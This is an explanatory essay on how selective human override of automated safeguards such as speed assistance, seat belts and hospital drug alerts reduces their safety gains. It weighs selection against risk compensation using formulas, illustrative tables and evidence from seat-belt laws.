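# Does selective human override erase the safety gains of automated assistance?

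## What it means to override an automated safeguard, and why it matters who does it

An automated safeguard is a device or program that prevents harm by acting for a person or advising them how to act. For example, some cars brake before a collision, and some hospital software warns doctors who prescribe two drugs that are dangerous together. People can override many of these safeguards, so how much harm they prevent depends on who overrides them and when, as well as on how well they work.

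Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) warns drivers about the speed limit or holds the car to it. *ISA-UK intelligent speed adaptation* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) describes a long trial in which British drivers used a fleet of Skoda estate cars fitted with the speed-limiting kind. Near the limit, a computer gave the engine only enough throttle to hold that speed, even if the driver pressed the accelerator harder, and it applied the brake if the car still ran more than 2 per cent over. A driver who wanted to go faster, perhaps to pass a slow vehicle, could override the system by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the pedal to the floor. The car then made a sound, the circle around the speed limit on the dashboard disappeared, and the pedal controlled the engine normally again. The system switched back on automatically once the speed dropped below the limit.

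### Overriding, switching off and never adopting

Pressing the red button is an override, which is a person's decision to set aside, on one occasion, what an automated safeguard does or advises. The Skodas also had a button above the radio that shut the whole system down until the driver turned off the ignition. Pressing that button is switching off, which means disabling a safeguard until someone or something turns it back on, in this case the next start of the car. The researchers put it there for breakdowns and told drivers not to use it in normal driving.

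*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for ISA in new cars, makes the same distinction. Manufacturers must report how much driving takes place with the system on and off, and separately how much takes place with the limit observed and overridden. Either figure alone can mislead, since a driver who switches the system off at the start of every journey never overrides it.

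Figures of this kind omit people who never adopt a safeguard. Whether someone counts as a non-adopter can also depend on the default setting. In an earlier British project, as Carsten and colleagues recount, voluntary ISA was off until the driver engaged it, and it had to be re-engaged every time the speed limit changed. In the later Skodas, it came on whenever the computer knew the limit. A driver who did nothing therefore counted as a refuser in the earlier cars but a user in the later ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a hospital study of medication warnings, counts doing nothing as an override. Its definition covers a physician leaving the order as it was, or changing it and then prescribing the same thing to the same patient within 48 hours.

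Terms vary across the literature. In *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) define "disengagement" as a temporary decision prompted by the situation and "disuse" as lasting avoidance, but they study both as disuse because repeated disengagement can become a habit. The meaning of "mandatory" also varies. In the ISA literature, it usually describes a system that the driver cannot override, or can override only in an emergency, whereas in European law it describes one that the manufacturer must fit but the driver may switch off.

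### Who overrides, and on which occasions

Selective override occurs when high-risk people override or switch off a safeguard more often than others do, or when people do so more often at high-risk moments. If one in ten drivers switches off intelligent speed assistance (ISA), and those drivers are no more dangerous than anyone else, ISA prevents about 10% fewer deaths than it could. If those same drivers would cause 40% of the deaths ISA could prevent, it prevents 40% fewer, even though the rate of use is the same.

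Selection between people means that risky people refuse a safeguard more often than careful people do. Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher who studied seat belts, used the term "selective recruitment" in *Estimating Fatality Reductions from Increased Safety Belt Use* (1987) for the finding that people who take up a safety measure are safer to begin with than those who do not. Jamson (2006) applied the idea to speed assistance in *Would those who need ISA, use it?*. She measured how fast each driver chose to go without the system, then let the same drivers turn it on or off as they liked, so that she could compare each driver's preferred speed with their use of the system.

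Selection between occasions happens within one person's driving or one doctor's shift. A driver may keep ISA on all week and override it on the one evening when he is late and the road is wet. Selection can also be helpful, as when someone skips the seat belt for the corner shop but fastens it for the motorway. Virginia Tech's *If you think seatbelt use inconvenient, consider the inconvenience of being injured* (2013) describes a US project that studied differences between drivers and then between trips. The researchers used video of ordinary trips to sort drivers into consistent users (belted on more than 95 per cent of trips), occasional users (40 to 85 per cent) and infrequent users (30 per cent or fewer), and looked for what set the groups apart. They then examined what distinguished the occasional users' belted trips from their unbelted ones.

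Hours with the safeguard off are a poor measure of either kind of selection, because what matters is how much danger arises in those hours. A driver who has disengaged ISA but is driving through a town centre below the limit has lost no protection, because the system would not have acted anyway. Jamson therefore recorded speed alongside the state of the system.

### The aggregate gain and the comparison it needs

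The potential gain of a safeguard is the harm it would prevent if everyone used it all the time and nobody changed their behaviour. The aggregate gain is the harm a population would suffer without the safeguard minus the harm it actually suffers with it, including when people override it. Both gains must use the same baseline, which is the same people on the same roads or in the same wards without the safeguard.

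Nobody can observe that baseline directly while the safeguard is in use. Comparing users with non-users is the easiest substitute, but a bad one, because it attributes the effects of the users' own caution to the safeguard. A device that did nothing could look very effective if only careful people switched it on. In *Safety belt effectiveness* (1996), Evans warned of this bias in seat belt research. The comparison also leaves people who refuse the safeguard out of the total, even though the harm they do is what is in question.

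Another comparison sets a safeguard with an override against the same safeguard without one. This measures how much the override reduces or increases safety, which is easy to confuse with the aggregate gain. A speed limiter might lose half its potential gain because people override it and still prevent many deaths compared with having no limiter.

### Selection, risk compensation and correct override

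If a safeguard prevents less harm than its engineers forecast, selection is one explanation. A rival explanation is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels protected. In a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000, Hedlund describes the theory as claiming that people "use up" the added safety through riskier actions. Risk compensation concerns people who keep the safeguard on, such as a driver with better brakes who follows the car ahead more closely.

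Evans gave this reaction a simple algebra in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from his book *Traffic Safety and the Driver*. Let ΔS_eng be the fractional fall in harm that engineers expect if users behave exactly as before, and ΔS_act the fall that occurs. Then

ΔS_act = (1 + f) × ΔS_eng

where f stands for the users' reaction. If they do not react, f is zero and the forecast holds. If f lies between −1 and 0, they use up part of the benefit, and at −1 they use up all of it. Below −1 the measure does harm. A positive f means that people became more careful than before. Evans disliked the phrase "risk compensation" because it assumes both a direction and a motive, and he preferred "human behavior feedback".

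Evans accounted for selective recruitment when he calculated the expected fall for seat belts, before he considered what f might be. An analyst who uses the equation without that step will forecast too large a benefit and blame the shortfall on drivers becoming reckless, when it arose only because drivers who were already reckless didn't wear belts.

If selection explains the difference, users and non-users differ even when neither group has the safeguard, and no individual has to change. If compensation explains it, the same person behaves differently with the protection than without it. Janssen (1994), in *Seat belt wearing and driving behaviour*, tested for both. He compared habitual belt wearers with non-wearers to look for selection, and he had the non-wearers drive a motorway route twice, once belted and once unbelted, to look for compensation. Two trips can reveal only a quick reaction,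 which may be why all the drivers came back for another test after a year.

Selective override alone can shrink the aggregate gain towards zero but cannot make it negative, because a person who overrides is roughly where he would have been without the safeguard. If a population ends up worse off than before, compensation or harm caused by the machine itself must also be involved.

In a correct override, the human was right and the machine was wrong. Medical researchers have studied these overrides most closely. They call an override appropriate if reviewers, using set criteria, judge it to have been clinically right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, gives examples of reasons that reviewers accept: the doctor will monitor the patient as recommended, or the patient has already tolerated the drug. The reviewers check such reasons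 against the patient's chart and guidelines.

Overrides should be judged by whether harm is rarer after them than it would have been had people complied. Good outcomes should follow if most overrides are correct, but most bad decisions also end well. A driver who speeds past a school usually hits nobody. Comparing harm after overrides with harm after compliance does not answer the question either. An intensive care doctor may override more warnings than a family doctor and see more patients come to harm, even if every override is correct, because treating sicker patients leads to more of both.

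Removing the override would distinguish the three explanations better than watching people use it. Under selection, harm would fall a good deal, because the safeguard would now cover the most dangerous users. Under compensation, harm would fall less than forecast. If the overrides were mostly correct, harm would rise.

### Why safeguards have overrides at all

The plainest reason to fit an override button, despite the risk that the wrong people will use it, is that machines make mistakes. The European Commission lists conditions that can make an ISA system get the limit wrong: missing, vandalised or misplaced signs, bad weather, and complicated local restrictions that no sign gives as a number. Its rules require the system to find the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80 per cent on each type of road. A car can therefore be wrong for up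 to 40 kilometres of the standard 400-kilometre test drive and still pass. If a car mistakes a motorway limit for that of a side street and the driver cannot override it, the car is itself a hazard.

Hospital warnings go wrong in more mundane ways. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to make doctors check a new patient's home medicines. It fired whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. In a 1997 paper that established much of the field's vocabulary, Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, their term for the neglect of automation. They trace many false alarms to designers who did not consider how rare the dangerous condition is. When a condition is rare, even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

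Sometimes a safeguard applies a rule correctly in a situation that calls for breaking it. A driver who meets an oncoming lorry halfway through overtaking may need to exceed the speed limit. Carsten and colleagues ran a simulator study of overtaking to find out whether some manoeuvres would become more dangerous if drivers could not override ISA.

People also want to stay in charge, for reasons beyond stubbornness. Control, trust and responsibility were among the themes in Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios's interviews with users of driver assistance (car systems that warn, brake or steer while a human remains the driver). Someone who expects to be held responsible for a crash may take over even from a system she trusts. Policy makers therefore face what Jamson calls a tough decision, because a compulsory limiter may turn the public against the idea, while drivers may not use a voluntary one.

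The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires manufacturers to fit intelligent speed assistance (ISA) and to let drivers switch it off and exceed the limit. Drivers must also be able to override emergency braking and lane keeping, but can switch these off only one at a time and through a sequence of actions. All of these systems must come back on the next time the car starts. The regulation forbids any off switch for the event data recorder, which stores what the car did just before and after a crash. The ISA requirement has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024, on the timetable in the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*.

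### What kinds of evidence can show

Seat belt laws are the oldest source of evidence. Belts are not automated, but these laws bring in reluctant users a few at a time, so researchers can see how much harm falls across a whole population as each new group complies. But many other things change in the same years.

Controlled trials come closest to the right baseline. In the British ISA trial, each driver spent a month without the system, four months with it and another month without it, so each driver's behavior could be compared with and without the system. Trials of this size record speeds and button presses well, but they are too small to measure effects on deaths. Surveys of drivers and observational checks of whether systems in ordinary cars are on cover more people, but they measure use and not its outcomes. Crash and driving records include outcomes for very large numbers of cars, but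 they mix the effect of the system with the character of the people who chose it.

Reviews of hospital alerts are the best source of evidence on correct overrides, because a second clinician can reread the chart and judge the decision. Other studies examine judges and caseworkers who overrule algorithms when making decisions about people, but a court that detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released.

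Selection can also bias the research itself. Carsten and colleagues recruited private motorists through newspaper advertisements and tried, with partial success, to balance those who meant to speed against those who did not. The American seat belt researchers warned that the recording equipment in the car may have deterred the risk-seeking drivers they most needed to observe.

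## How much of the safety gain selective override can remove

The harm that a safeguard prevents depends on three quantities that can differ from person to person. Let r be the harm, counting injuries to anyone, that would result from a person's driving or prescribing over a year without the safeguard. Let e be the fraction of that harm that the safeguard removes while it is on, and let u be the fraction of the year for which the person leaves it on. The harm prevented is then r·e·u. The average gain per person is E[r·e·u], where E[ ] means the average over the whole population. If everyone left the safeguard on all year, u would be 1 for each person, so the potential gain is E[r·e].

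An analyst can include selection between occasions as well as between people by averaging over trips or prescriptions instead of people and giving each one its own r. The algebra stays the same.

### Harm-weighted use

Suppose first that e is the same for everyone. It cancels when we divide the gain by the potential gain:

share of the potential gain kept = E[r·u] / E[r]

This ratio is harm-weighted use, the share of expected harm, rather than of people or hours, that arises while the safeguard is on. "Expected" here means the harm there would be without the safeguard. The covariance of r and u is E[r·u] − E[r]·E[u], so the ratio can also be written as

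E[r·u] / E[r] = E[u] + Cov(r,u) / E[r]

The first term is the ordinary rate of use. The second corrects for selection. It is negative if risky people use the safeguard less than others, zero if use is unrelated to risk, and positive if risky people use it more.

American road safety officials calculate a version of harm-weighted use for seat belts. Wang and Blincoe (2003), in *Belt Use Regression Model*, a research note from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, call it use in potentially fatal crashes. In 2001, roadside observers saw 75% of people wearing belts. Only 40% of those who died in crashes had worn one, but that figure understates use in these crashes because belts saved many other wearers. To include those survivors, the method divides the number of belted deaths by 1 − e. If belts halve the risk of death (a round number for illustration), 40 belted deaths represent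 80 belted people in crashes that would have killed them unbelted. Adding the 60 unbelted deaths makes 140 people, of whom 57% wore belts. The agency's own figure for 2001, which uses separate effectiveness rates for each seat and type of vehicle, is also 57%.

Some of the 18-point difference between 75% and 57% comes from selection, and some comes from how observers count, because they look at front seats in daylight. Belt use in potentially fatal crashes was 65% by day and 46% at night, and it was lower in the back than in the front. A daytime survey of front seats would therefore overstate belt use even if belted and unbelted people were equally careful drivers.

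### How risky the refusers have to be

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the loss grows as the drivers who override become riskier. Suppose 20% of drivers switch a safeguard off permanently and the other 80% never do, and each of the 20% is k times as risky as each of the rest. If a driver who keeps it on has a risk of 1, the 80% account for 0.8 units of harm and the 20% for 0.2k, so the share of the potential gain kept is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2k).

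| k (risk of those who switch off, relative to the rest) | Their share of expected harm | Share of the potential gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 43% | 57% |
| 5 | 56% | 44% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% |
| 36 | 90% | 10% |

*Illustration: 20% of drivers switch off, and the safeguard works equally well for everyone.*

The covariance formula gives the same answers. At k = 3, the average risk is 1.4 and the covariance is −0.32, so the correction is −0.32/1.4 ≈ −0.23, which gives 0.80 − 0.23 = 0.57.

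Half the gain goes at k = 4, but losing nine tenths of it takes k = 36. If a share q of people switch off, the k that leaves a share s of the gain is

k = [(1 − q)/q] × [(1 − s)/s]

If half of all drivers switched off the assistance, they would have to be nine times as risky as everyone else to remove nine tenths of the safety gain. If only 5% did, they would have to be 171 times as risky. Selective override can therefore remove nearly all of a gain only if switching off is very common or if a few people cause almost all the harm.

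Solving the same formula for k with the American belt figures for 2001 gives k = 2.3, which is probably too high because the two figures cover different seats and hours. The formula can also help identify a bad measurement. In *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), another chapter of his book, Evans gives two estimates of helmet use by motorcyclists in American states that required helmets. Observers in cities saw 99.7% of riders wearing one by day, but the death records implied 76% among riders in severe crashes. For selection to explain that gap, riders without helmets would have to be about 105 times as likely to have a severe crash as riders with them. Evans concluded without this calculation that differences in crash rates could not come close to explaining the discrepancy, and he had no satisfactory explanation for it.

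Real populations don't divide into two groups. Evans therefore ranks drivers from the most to the least willing to wear a belt and lets crash risk rise steadily along the ranking. He sets the steepness from one observation, that unbelted drivers crashed 53% more often than belted ones when 14% of drivers wore belts. If a share u of drivers wear belts, the share of the potential gain kept is then

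u × (1 + 0.4692u²) / 1.4692

At 80% use this comes to 71%. The most reluctant driver on this curve is only about 2.4 times as risky as the most willing, and selection never removes more than about 12 percentage points of the potential gain. Evans (1987) described the effect of selective recruitment on expected fatality reductions as relatively small, at most 5.3% in either direction.

Selection can be much stronger in other fields. In *Screening and Selection*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) studied the American recommendation that women start breast cancer screening at 40. Women who started because of the recommendation were less likely to have cancer than those who had chosen to start younger, and also less likely than those who never went. The researchers estimated how many deaths moving the recommended age to 45 would cause. Their estimate would have been three times as large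 if the women who follow the recommendation were a random sample. Selection had therefore removed about two thirds of the effect that a forecaster would expect from the number of women screened.

How much selection can reduce the safety gain depends on how unequal people's risks are. A covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and when 80% of people always use a safeguard and 20% never do, the standard deviation of u is 0.4. If the standard deviation of risk equals the average risk, the correction is at most 40 percentage points, which would leave 40% of the gain. Removing nine tenths of the gain would require a standard deviation of risk 1.75 times the average. Crash records make risk look more unequal than it is, because in any one year most drivers have no crash and a few unlucky ones have one. Treating all of that variation as differences in underlying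 risk would overstate how much of the gain selection could remove.

### What can turn the gain into a loss

As noted earlier, selection alone cannot make the gain negative. In the formula, r and u are never below zero, so the average of r × e × u can be negative only if the safeguard itself does harm (a negative e).

Risk compensation can take the total below zero. Suppose that having the safeguard on leads a user to take more risk, which raises their harm by a factor of 1 + c before the safeguard acts. The safeguard then removes a fraction e of the larger amount, which leaves r(1 + c)(1 − e). The user is no better off than before when (1 + c)(1 − e) = 1, which means

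c = e / (1 − e)

A safeguard that removes 20% of harm loses its whole benefit if users take 25% more risk, while one that removes 50% keeps some benefit unless they take at least 100% more. If e is the share of harm removed and c is the proportional increase in risk, then f in the earlier equation equals −c(1 − e)/e, and the break-even point is Evans's f = −1.

Ioannidis (2021) reached matching numbers for vaccines in *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation*. When infection is rare, exposure has to rise 1.25-fold to cancel the benefit of a vaccine with an efficacy of 0.2, 2.5-fold at 0.6 and about fivefold at 0.8. When infection is common, the benefit is harder to cancel because many of the extra exposures fall on people who would have caught the disease anyway. Serious crashes are rare on any one trip, so the simple formula suits driving.

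Estimates of c for driver assistance are scarce. Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, lent cars to 40 drivers from the Boston area for about four weeks. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed but slows the car to keep its distance from the one in front. The drivers were speeding 95% of the time with it on and 77% of the time with it off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), estimates that the extra speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. That figure comes from a standard formula relating speed to crash outcomes, not from a study of actual crashes. With c at 10%, adaptive cruise control would still reduce fatal crashes overall if its other effects, such as longer following distances, removed more than about 9% of them. This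 calculation doesn't depend on why the drivers sped more. The extra speed may have little to do with feeling protected, since the buttons in these cars changed the set speed in steps of 5 mph, which makes it easy to settle on a number above the limit.

People often use up part of an added safety margin, but not all of it. In an experiment described in the chapter on user responses from Science Serving Society, Evans and Herman asked drivers to judge the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. Better acceleration gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps. The same chapter also describes a safety measure with a worse outcome than doing nothing. Over five years, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians, relative to the number crossing, on painted crossings as on unpainted ones. Evans calls this clear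 evidence of a perverse effect, though cities may also paint crossings where the traffic is worst.

Compensation may also be absent where theory predicts it. Ioannidis worried that vaccinated people, tired of months of distancing, would return to normal life all at once. *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* found that people's behaviour was overall unrelated to whether they had been vaccinated themselves, but that they took more risks when vaccination was rising in the population around them. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people would miss this response, because both groups would show it.

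When selection and compensation occur together, their effects multiply. Suppose the drivers in the table with k = 3 have a safeguard that halves harm when it is on. Because of selection, it covers only 57% of the total harm. If the drivers who keep it on take 20% more risk, it removes 40% of their original harm instead of 50%, which is four fifths of the full reduction. The population therefore keeps 0.57 × 0.8, or about 46%, of the potential gain.

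#### Harm to other people

If a safeguard protects only its user, a smaller increase in risk is enough to cancel its benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that half the harm from driving falls on people outside the car, and that a device halves the harm to people inside it but does nothing for anyone else. The device removes 25% of the total harm. If its users then drive more dangerously, the risk rises for everyone. A 33% rise would cancel the benefit, compared with 100% if all the harm fell on the users.

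Infectious disease makes this worse, because one person's risk adds to everyone else's. Talamàs and Vohra (2018), in *Go Big or Go Home*, showed mathematically that a free and perfectly safe vaccine can leave everyone worse off if it is partly effective. *Predicting the impact of a partially effective HIV vaccine* modelled this possibility for South Africa. A 40% effective vaccine given to 75% of people would prevent 61,000 infections over ten years if behaviour stayed the same, and 46,000 if vaccinated people used condoms a quarter less. Some larger increases in risky behaviour could make the epidemic worse, but only if the vaccine were less than 43% effective.

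Many car systems protect other people too. Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions*, analysed Texas police reports of crashes between two vehicles going the same way. When the striking car had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, the other driver's risk of injury was about 10 percentage points lower in sideswipes and 4 to 7 points lower in rear-end crashes. The researchers present these as associations, since cars with and without the system may differ in other ways. If the effect is real, a driver who switches the system off also removes protection from strangers, which is why r has to include harm to everyone.

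#### Other safeguards on the same switch

Turning off one safety system sometimes turns off others. Honda's *Vehicle Stability Assist (VSA), aka Electronic Stability Control (ESC), System*, a page of an owner's manual, explains that drivers of some cars with manual transmissions can disable stability control completely in one driving mode. Doing so also disables the system that brakes before a collision and the one that keeps the car from leaving the road. Nissan's *Qashqai 2025 Owners Manual* says that automatic emergency braking does not work when stability control is off, regardless of the menu setting. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* will generally forbid an off switch for emergency braking in most cars built from September 2029, but it will still allow the braking to be disabled when the driver activates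 another system that interferes with it.

A link like this can make a useful new safeguard harmful on balance. Suppose, for illustration, that every car already has emergency braking that removes 20% of all harm, and that a manufacturer adds a speed warning that removes another 5%. Annoyed drivers can silence the warning only with a button that also disables the braking. The warning removes 5% of the harm that would arise with the button untouched, but pressing the button gives up the braking's 20% reduction in the harm that would arise afterwards. The gain and loss balance when the people who press the button account for a fifth of all expected harm. If they are three times as risky as other drivers, 8% of drivers are enough to reach that point. Here selection does help to decide whether the total is positive, because it determines how much of the harm arises with both systems off.

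### Correct overrides

So far e has been positive, which assumes that the safeguard is always right. On some occasions it does harm, as when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there or software steers a doctor away from the best drug. On those occasions e is negative, and a person who overrides prevents harm. The gain then has three parts:

gain = potential gain − harm let in by mistaken overrides + harm avoided by correct ones

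The potential gain is the net benefit of full compliance, after subtracting the harm from the safeguard's own mistakes, so people who override it with good judgement can achieve more. Suppose full compliance with a hospital's warnings would prevent 50 injuries and cause 10, for a potential gain of 40. If doctors' overrides avoid 8 of the 10 but allow 15 of the 50, the gain is 40 − 15 + 8 = 33. If they allow only 5 of the 50, the gain is 43, which is more than full compliance would achieve.

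People vary in whether they override on the right occasions, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews evidence of both good and bad overrides. In a trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, about two thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on things the algorithm did not know. In a study by Sele and Chugunova, however, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations, where overrides are most needed. A study reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026) found that some judges who receive algorithmic advice do better than the algorithm, which an average for all judges would hide.

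### When the safeguard works better for some people than others

If e varies, drivers are weighted by preventable harm, r × e, and the share of the potential gain kept becomes E[r·e·u]/E[r·e]. In the two-group illustration, this multiplies k by how well the safeguard would have worked for those who switch it off, relative to the other drivers. With k = 3, the population kept 57% of the gain. That share rises to 73% if the safeguard would have worked only half as well for the risky drivers (an effective k of 1.5), and falls to 40% if it would have worked twice as well for them (an effective k of 6).

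A speed limiter probably belongs in the second case, because nearly all of its benefit comes from drivers who would otherwise exceed the limit, and they have the most reason to switch it off. Emergency braking may be closer to the first. Anowar and colleagues summarise earlier research in which the rear-end crashes that cars with the system still had were disproportionately on snow or ice and on roads with limits of 70 mph or more. They also cite a reduction of 49% in rear-end crashes with any injury, but 42% in those with a fatal or serious one. A driver going very fast on an icy road is at high risk but may get less than the average benefit from leaving the system on.

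### What a study has to measure

To estimate how much of the safety gain selective override removes, researchers need r for both the people who override and those who don't. They have to measure r without the safeguard or correct for its effect, as Wang and Blincoe correct for the lives seat belts have saved. They also need to know when the safeguard was off and how dangerous those moments were. Finally, they need e, including for people who refuse the safeguard, and e is harder to estimate than it seems.

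As explained earlier, comparing users with non-users does not give e, and placebo trials show how large the error can be. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes an analysis of women taking a placebo in a trial. Those who took less than 80% of their pills died at 1.56 times the rate of those who took more. If the pills had caused that difference, the placebo would have cut the death rate by 36%.

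Random assignment solves part of this problem. If researchers assign a safeguard to cars or wards by lot, then compare everyone who got it, whether or not they used it, with everyone who did not, the difference is the aggregate gain with all the overriding included. It does not show what the safeguard would have done for those who refused it. Analysts can try to estimate that by adjusting for differences between people who comply and people who don't. In one heart drug trial, patients who took their placebo faithfully lived longer than those who did not, which led some to give up on such adjustments. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, use the same trial to defend them. The method depends on having measured the differences that matter, which for drivers would include how fast they go without the safeguard.

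The study must also check whether users take more risks than before, whether people outside the car or the ward's usual routine are harmed, which other systems go off at the same time, and how often overrides were right.

The override rate alone doesn't show how much of the safety gain is lost. In a hypothetical hospital, software issues 1,000 warnings, of which 20 concern real and equally serious dangers and the rest are false alarms. If doctors accept 50 warnings, including 18 of the real ones, the override rate is 95% and the hospital keeps 90% of the potential gain. If they accept 950 but dismiss 18 of the real ones, the override rate is 5% and the hospital keeps 10%.

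## What seat belt laws showed about the people who comply last

Victoria, Australia, made seat belts compulsory in December 1970, and by mid-1990 forty countries had similar laws, according to Evans's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness*. In the UK, belt use rose from about 40% to 90% when the law took effect in January 1983. In the United States, only about 14% of drivers wore belts before New York introduced the first state law at the end of 1984, and a typical state law raised use from 16% to 45%.

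Deaths fell too, but by less than advocates of the laws had promised. To see how large the fall should have been, suppose that belted and unbelted drivers are equally likely to crash. If use rises by Δu from a starting level u₀, and a belt removes a fraction E of its wearer's risk of death, deaths fall by

E × Δu / (1 − E × u₀)

The denominator accounts for the deaths that belts were already preventing among drivers who wore them. With E at 41%, the value Evans used, the American laws should have reduced deaths by 12.7% among the people they covered. Four national studies found that deaths fell by 6 to 9%.

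Evans attributed the shortfall to selective recruitment, since the more careful of the unbelted drivers complied first. In a study of earlier safety rules, the economist Sam Peltzman had already offered the rival explanation, risk compensation, in which protected drivers become less careful. Pedestrian and cyclist deaths help distinguish the two explanations, because a driver's belt doesn't protect people outside the car. If newly belted drivers become less careful, these deaths should rise after a belt law. If selective recruitment explains the entire shortfall, they should stay the same.

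### How much more often unbelted drivers crash

Evans found that unbelted drivers crash 53% more often than belted drivers by averaging seven estimates, which range from 28% to 86%. For four of them, researchers photographed approaching cars on Michigan roads, noted whether the driver wore a belt, and used the number plate to find the owner's record of crashes and traffic offences. They dropped cases where the photographed driver did not match the owner's age or sex. The other three estimates come from federal records of fatal daytime crashes, and include counts of the pedestrians and motorcyclists killed in collisions with belted and unbelted drivers.

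The estimates from two-vehicle crashes are the lowest, at 28 to 37%, while those that mostly reflect single-vehicle crashes run from 57 to 86%. Careful drivers still get hit by other people, which narrows the difference in two-vehicle crashes. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) found that in ordinary driving on a Detroit freeway, unbelted drivers also tended to follow the car ahead more closely and more often left a gap of a second or less.

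Suppose seat belts prevent 42% of deaths and use rises from no drivers to half of them. If all drivers are equally at risk, deaths fall by 21%. But if the drivers who remain unbelted crash 53% more often, then without belts there would be 153 deaths in the reluctant half for every 100 in the willing half. Belts prevent 42 of those 253 deaths, or about 17%, which is four percentage points below the equal-risk forecast. That shortfall disappears when the reluctant half buckles up too. Deaths then fall by the full 42%, with 25 points coming from the reluctant half and 17 from the willing half.

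Hunter, Stutts and colleagues (1988), in *Overrepresentation of Seat Belt Non-Users in Traffic Crashes*, compared the driving records of belted and unbelted drivers in North Carolina. In the summer of 1987 they gave out 10,000 questionnaires at 72 roadside sites, using colour codes to mark which drivers were wearing belts. They matched 4,505 replies to the state's driving records for 1983 to 1986. Drivers seen without a belt had 35% more accidents and 69% more traffic violations per driver. Belt tickets cannot explain the violations, because the state began fining unbelted drivers only around the start of 1987. The difference in violations remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex and annual mileage.

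The two groups' accident records overlapped heavily, though. Over the four years, 79% of the unbelted drivers had no accident, compared with 83% of the belted ones. Single-vehicle crashes made up 14% of accidents among drivers who said they rarely or never wore belts, against 5% among those who said they always did, but the first group's crashes were no more severe by the measures in the police records. About half the questionnaires were not returned, and if the most reckless drivers were the least likely to return one, the true difference is larger.

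*Safety belt effectiveness* used a better measure of severity, the change in the car's speed during the crash, and found that drivers in harder crashes were less likely to be wearing a belt. Ignoring this link makes belts appear to prevent 60% of injuries, when the figure is nearer 40%. For deaths, Evans relied on an earlier estimate, made by a method free of this bias, that belts cut a driver's risk by 42%, plus or minus 4 percentage points.

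In theory, a belt's effectiveness falls from 100% in the gentlest crashes to zero in the most violent ones. The last people to comply are at higher risk, but a belt may remove a smaller share of that risk if their crashes are more violent. Evans's equation uses the same effectiveness for everyone, so it probably overstates the safety gain from getting these last people to wear belts.

People who wear seat belts only some of the time may wear them more on riskier trips, or less. Virginia Tech reports that occasional wearers were more likely to buckle up on high-speed roads, and part-time wearers in North Carolina named bad weather, long trips and children in the car as reasons to buckle up. But belt use seems to fall late at night, judging by the American crash figures for 2001 and by British observers, who noticed lower use around pub closing time.

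### Which drivers the laws moved

Dee (1998), in *Reconsidering the effects of seat belt laws and their enforcement status*, combined federal counts of belt use with telephone surveys from 1985 to 1993. He found that men, drinkers and young people, who are the most likely to crash, responded significantly less to the laws than others did. Earlier studies had also greatly overestimated how much the laws raised belt use, he found, because they credited the laws with changes that had other causes. In his account, the smaller increase explained the modest fall in deaths without risk compensation.

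In North Carolina, very few drivers with two or more violations had increased their belt use because of the law. Hunter and colleagues also telephoned 204 drivers and asked how large a fine would make them buckle up on every trip. Forty percent said no fine would, including two thirds of those who never wore a belt. But nearly half of those who wore belts rarely or sometimes had first put one on when the $25 fine took effect, and 69% of those asked said they would wear one every time for a large cut in their insurance payments.

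Some British passengers may have avoided the seat belt law by moving to the back, where it did not apply. After the law took effect, deaths in the back rose by 27%, according to an analysis by the statisticians Harvey and Durbin that Evans describes. Evans found it convincing that unwilling wearers had moved, partly because he knew for certain of one person who had. The alternative, that drivers were having 27% more severe crashes, is hard to reconcile with an 18% fall in driver deaths. If no one had changed seats, belts would have had to prevent about 55% of deaths for both figures to be true.

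Refusal can also continue for decades after a law takes effect. *Third of people killed in highway accidents were not wearing a seat belt* (DutchNews.nl, 2019) reports that almost a third of the 71 drivers and passengers who died on Dutch national roads in 2017 were unbelted, and that police could not tell for another 11. If we exclude the unknown cases and account for the wearers whom belts saved, roughly a quarter of the people in crashes severe enough to kill someone without a belt were unbelted.

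#### Do the last recruits save the most lives?

If the lowest-risk drivers comply first, each extra point of belt use should save more lives than the one before. On Evans's curve, raising use from 80% to 90% saves 1.85 times as many lives as raising it from 20% to 30%. Japanese records fit this pattern. When researchers compared several mathematical models with daytime and nighttime deaths from 1979 to 2001, the best fit in every data set was an exponential model in which high-risk drivers start wearing belts in order of increasing risk as overall use becomes high. This evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred who complied from death totals, so a fall in deaths for any other reason during those years could be mistaken for dangerous drivers starting to wear belts.

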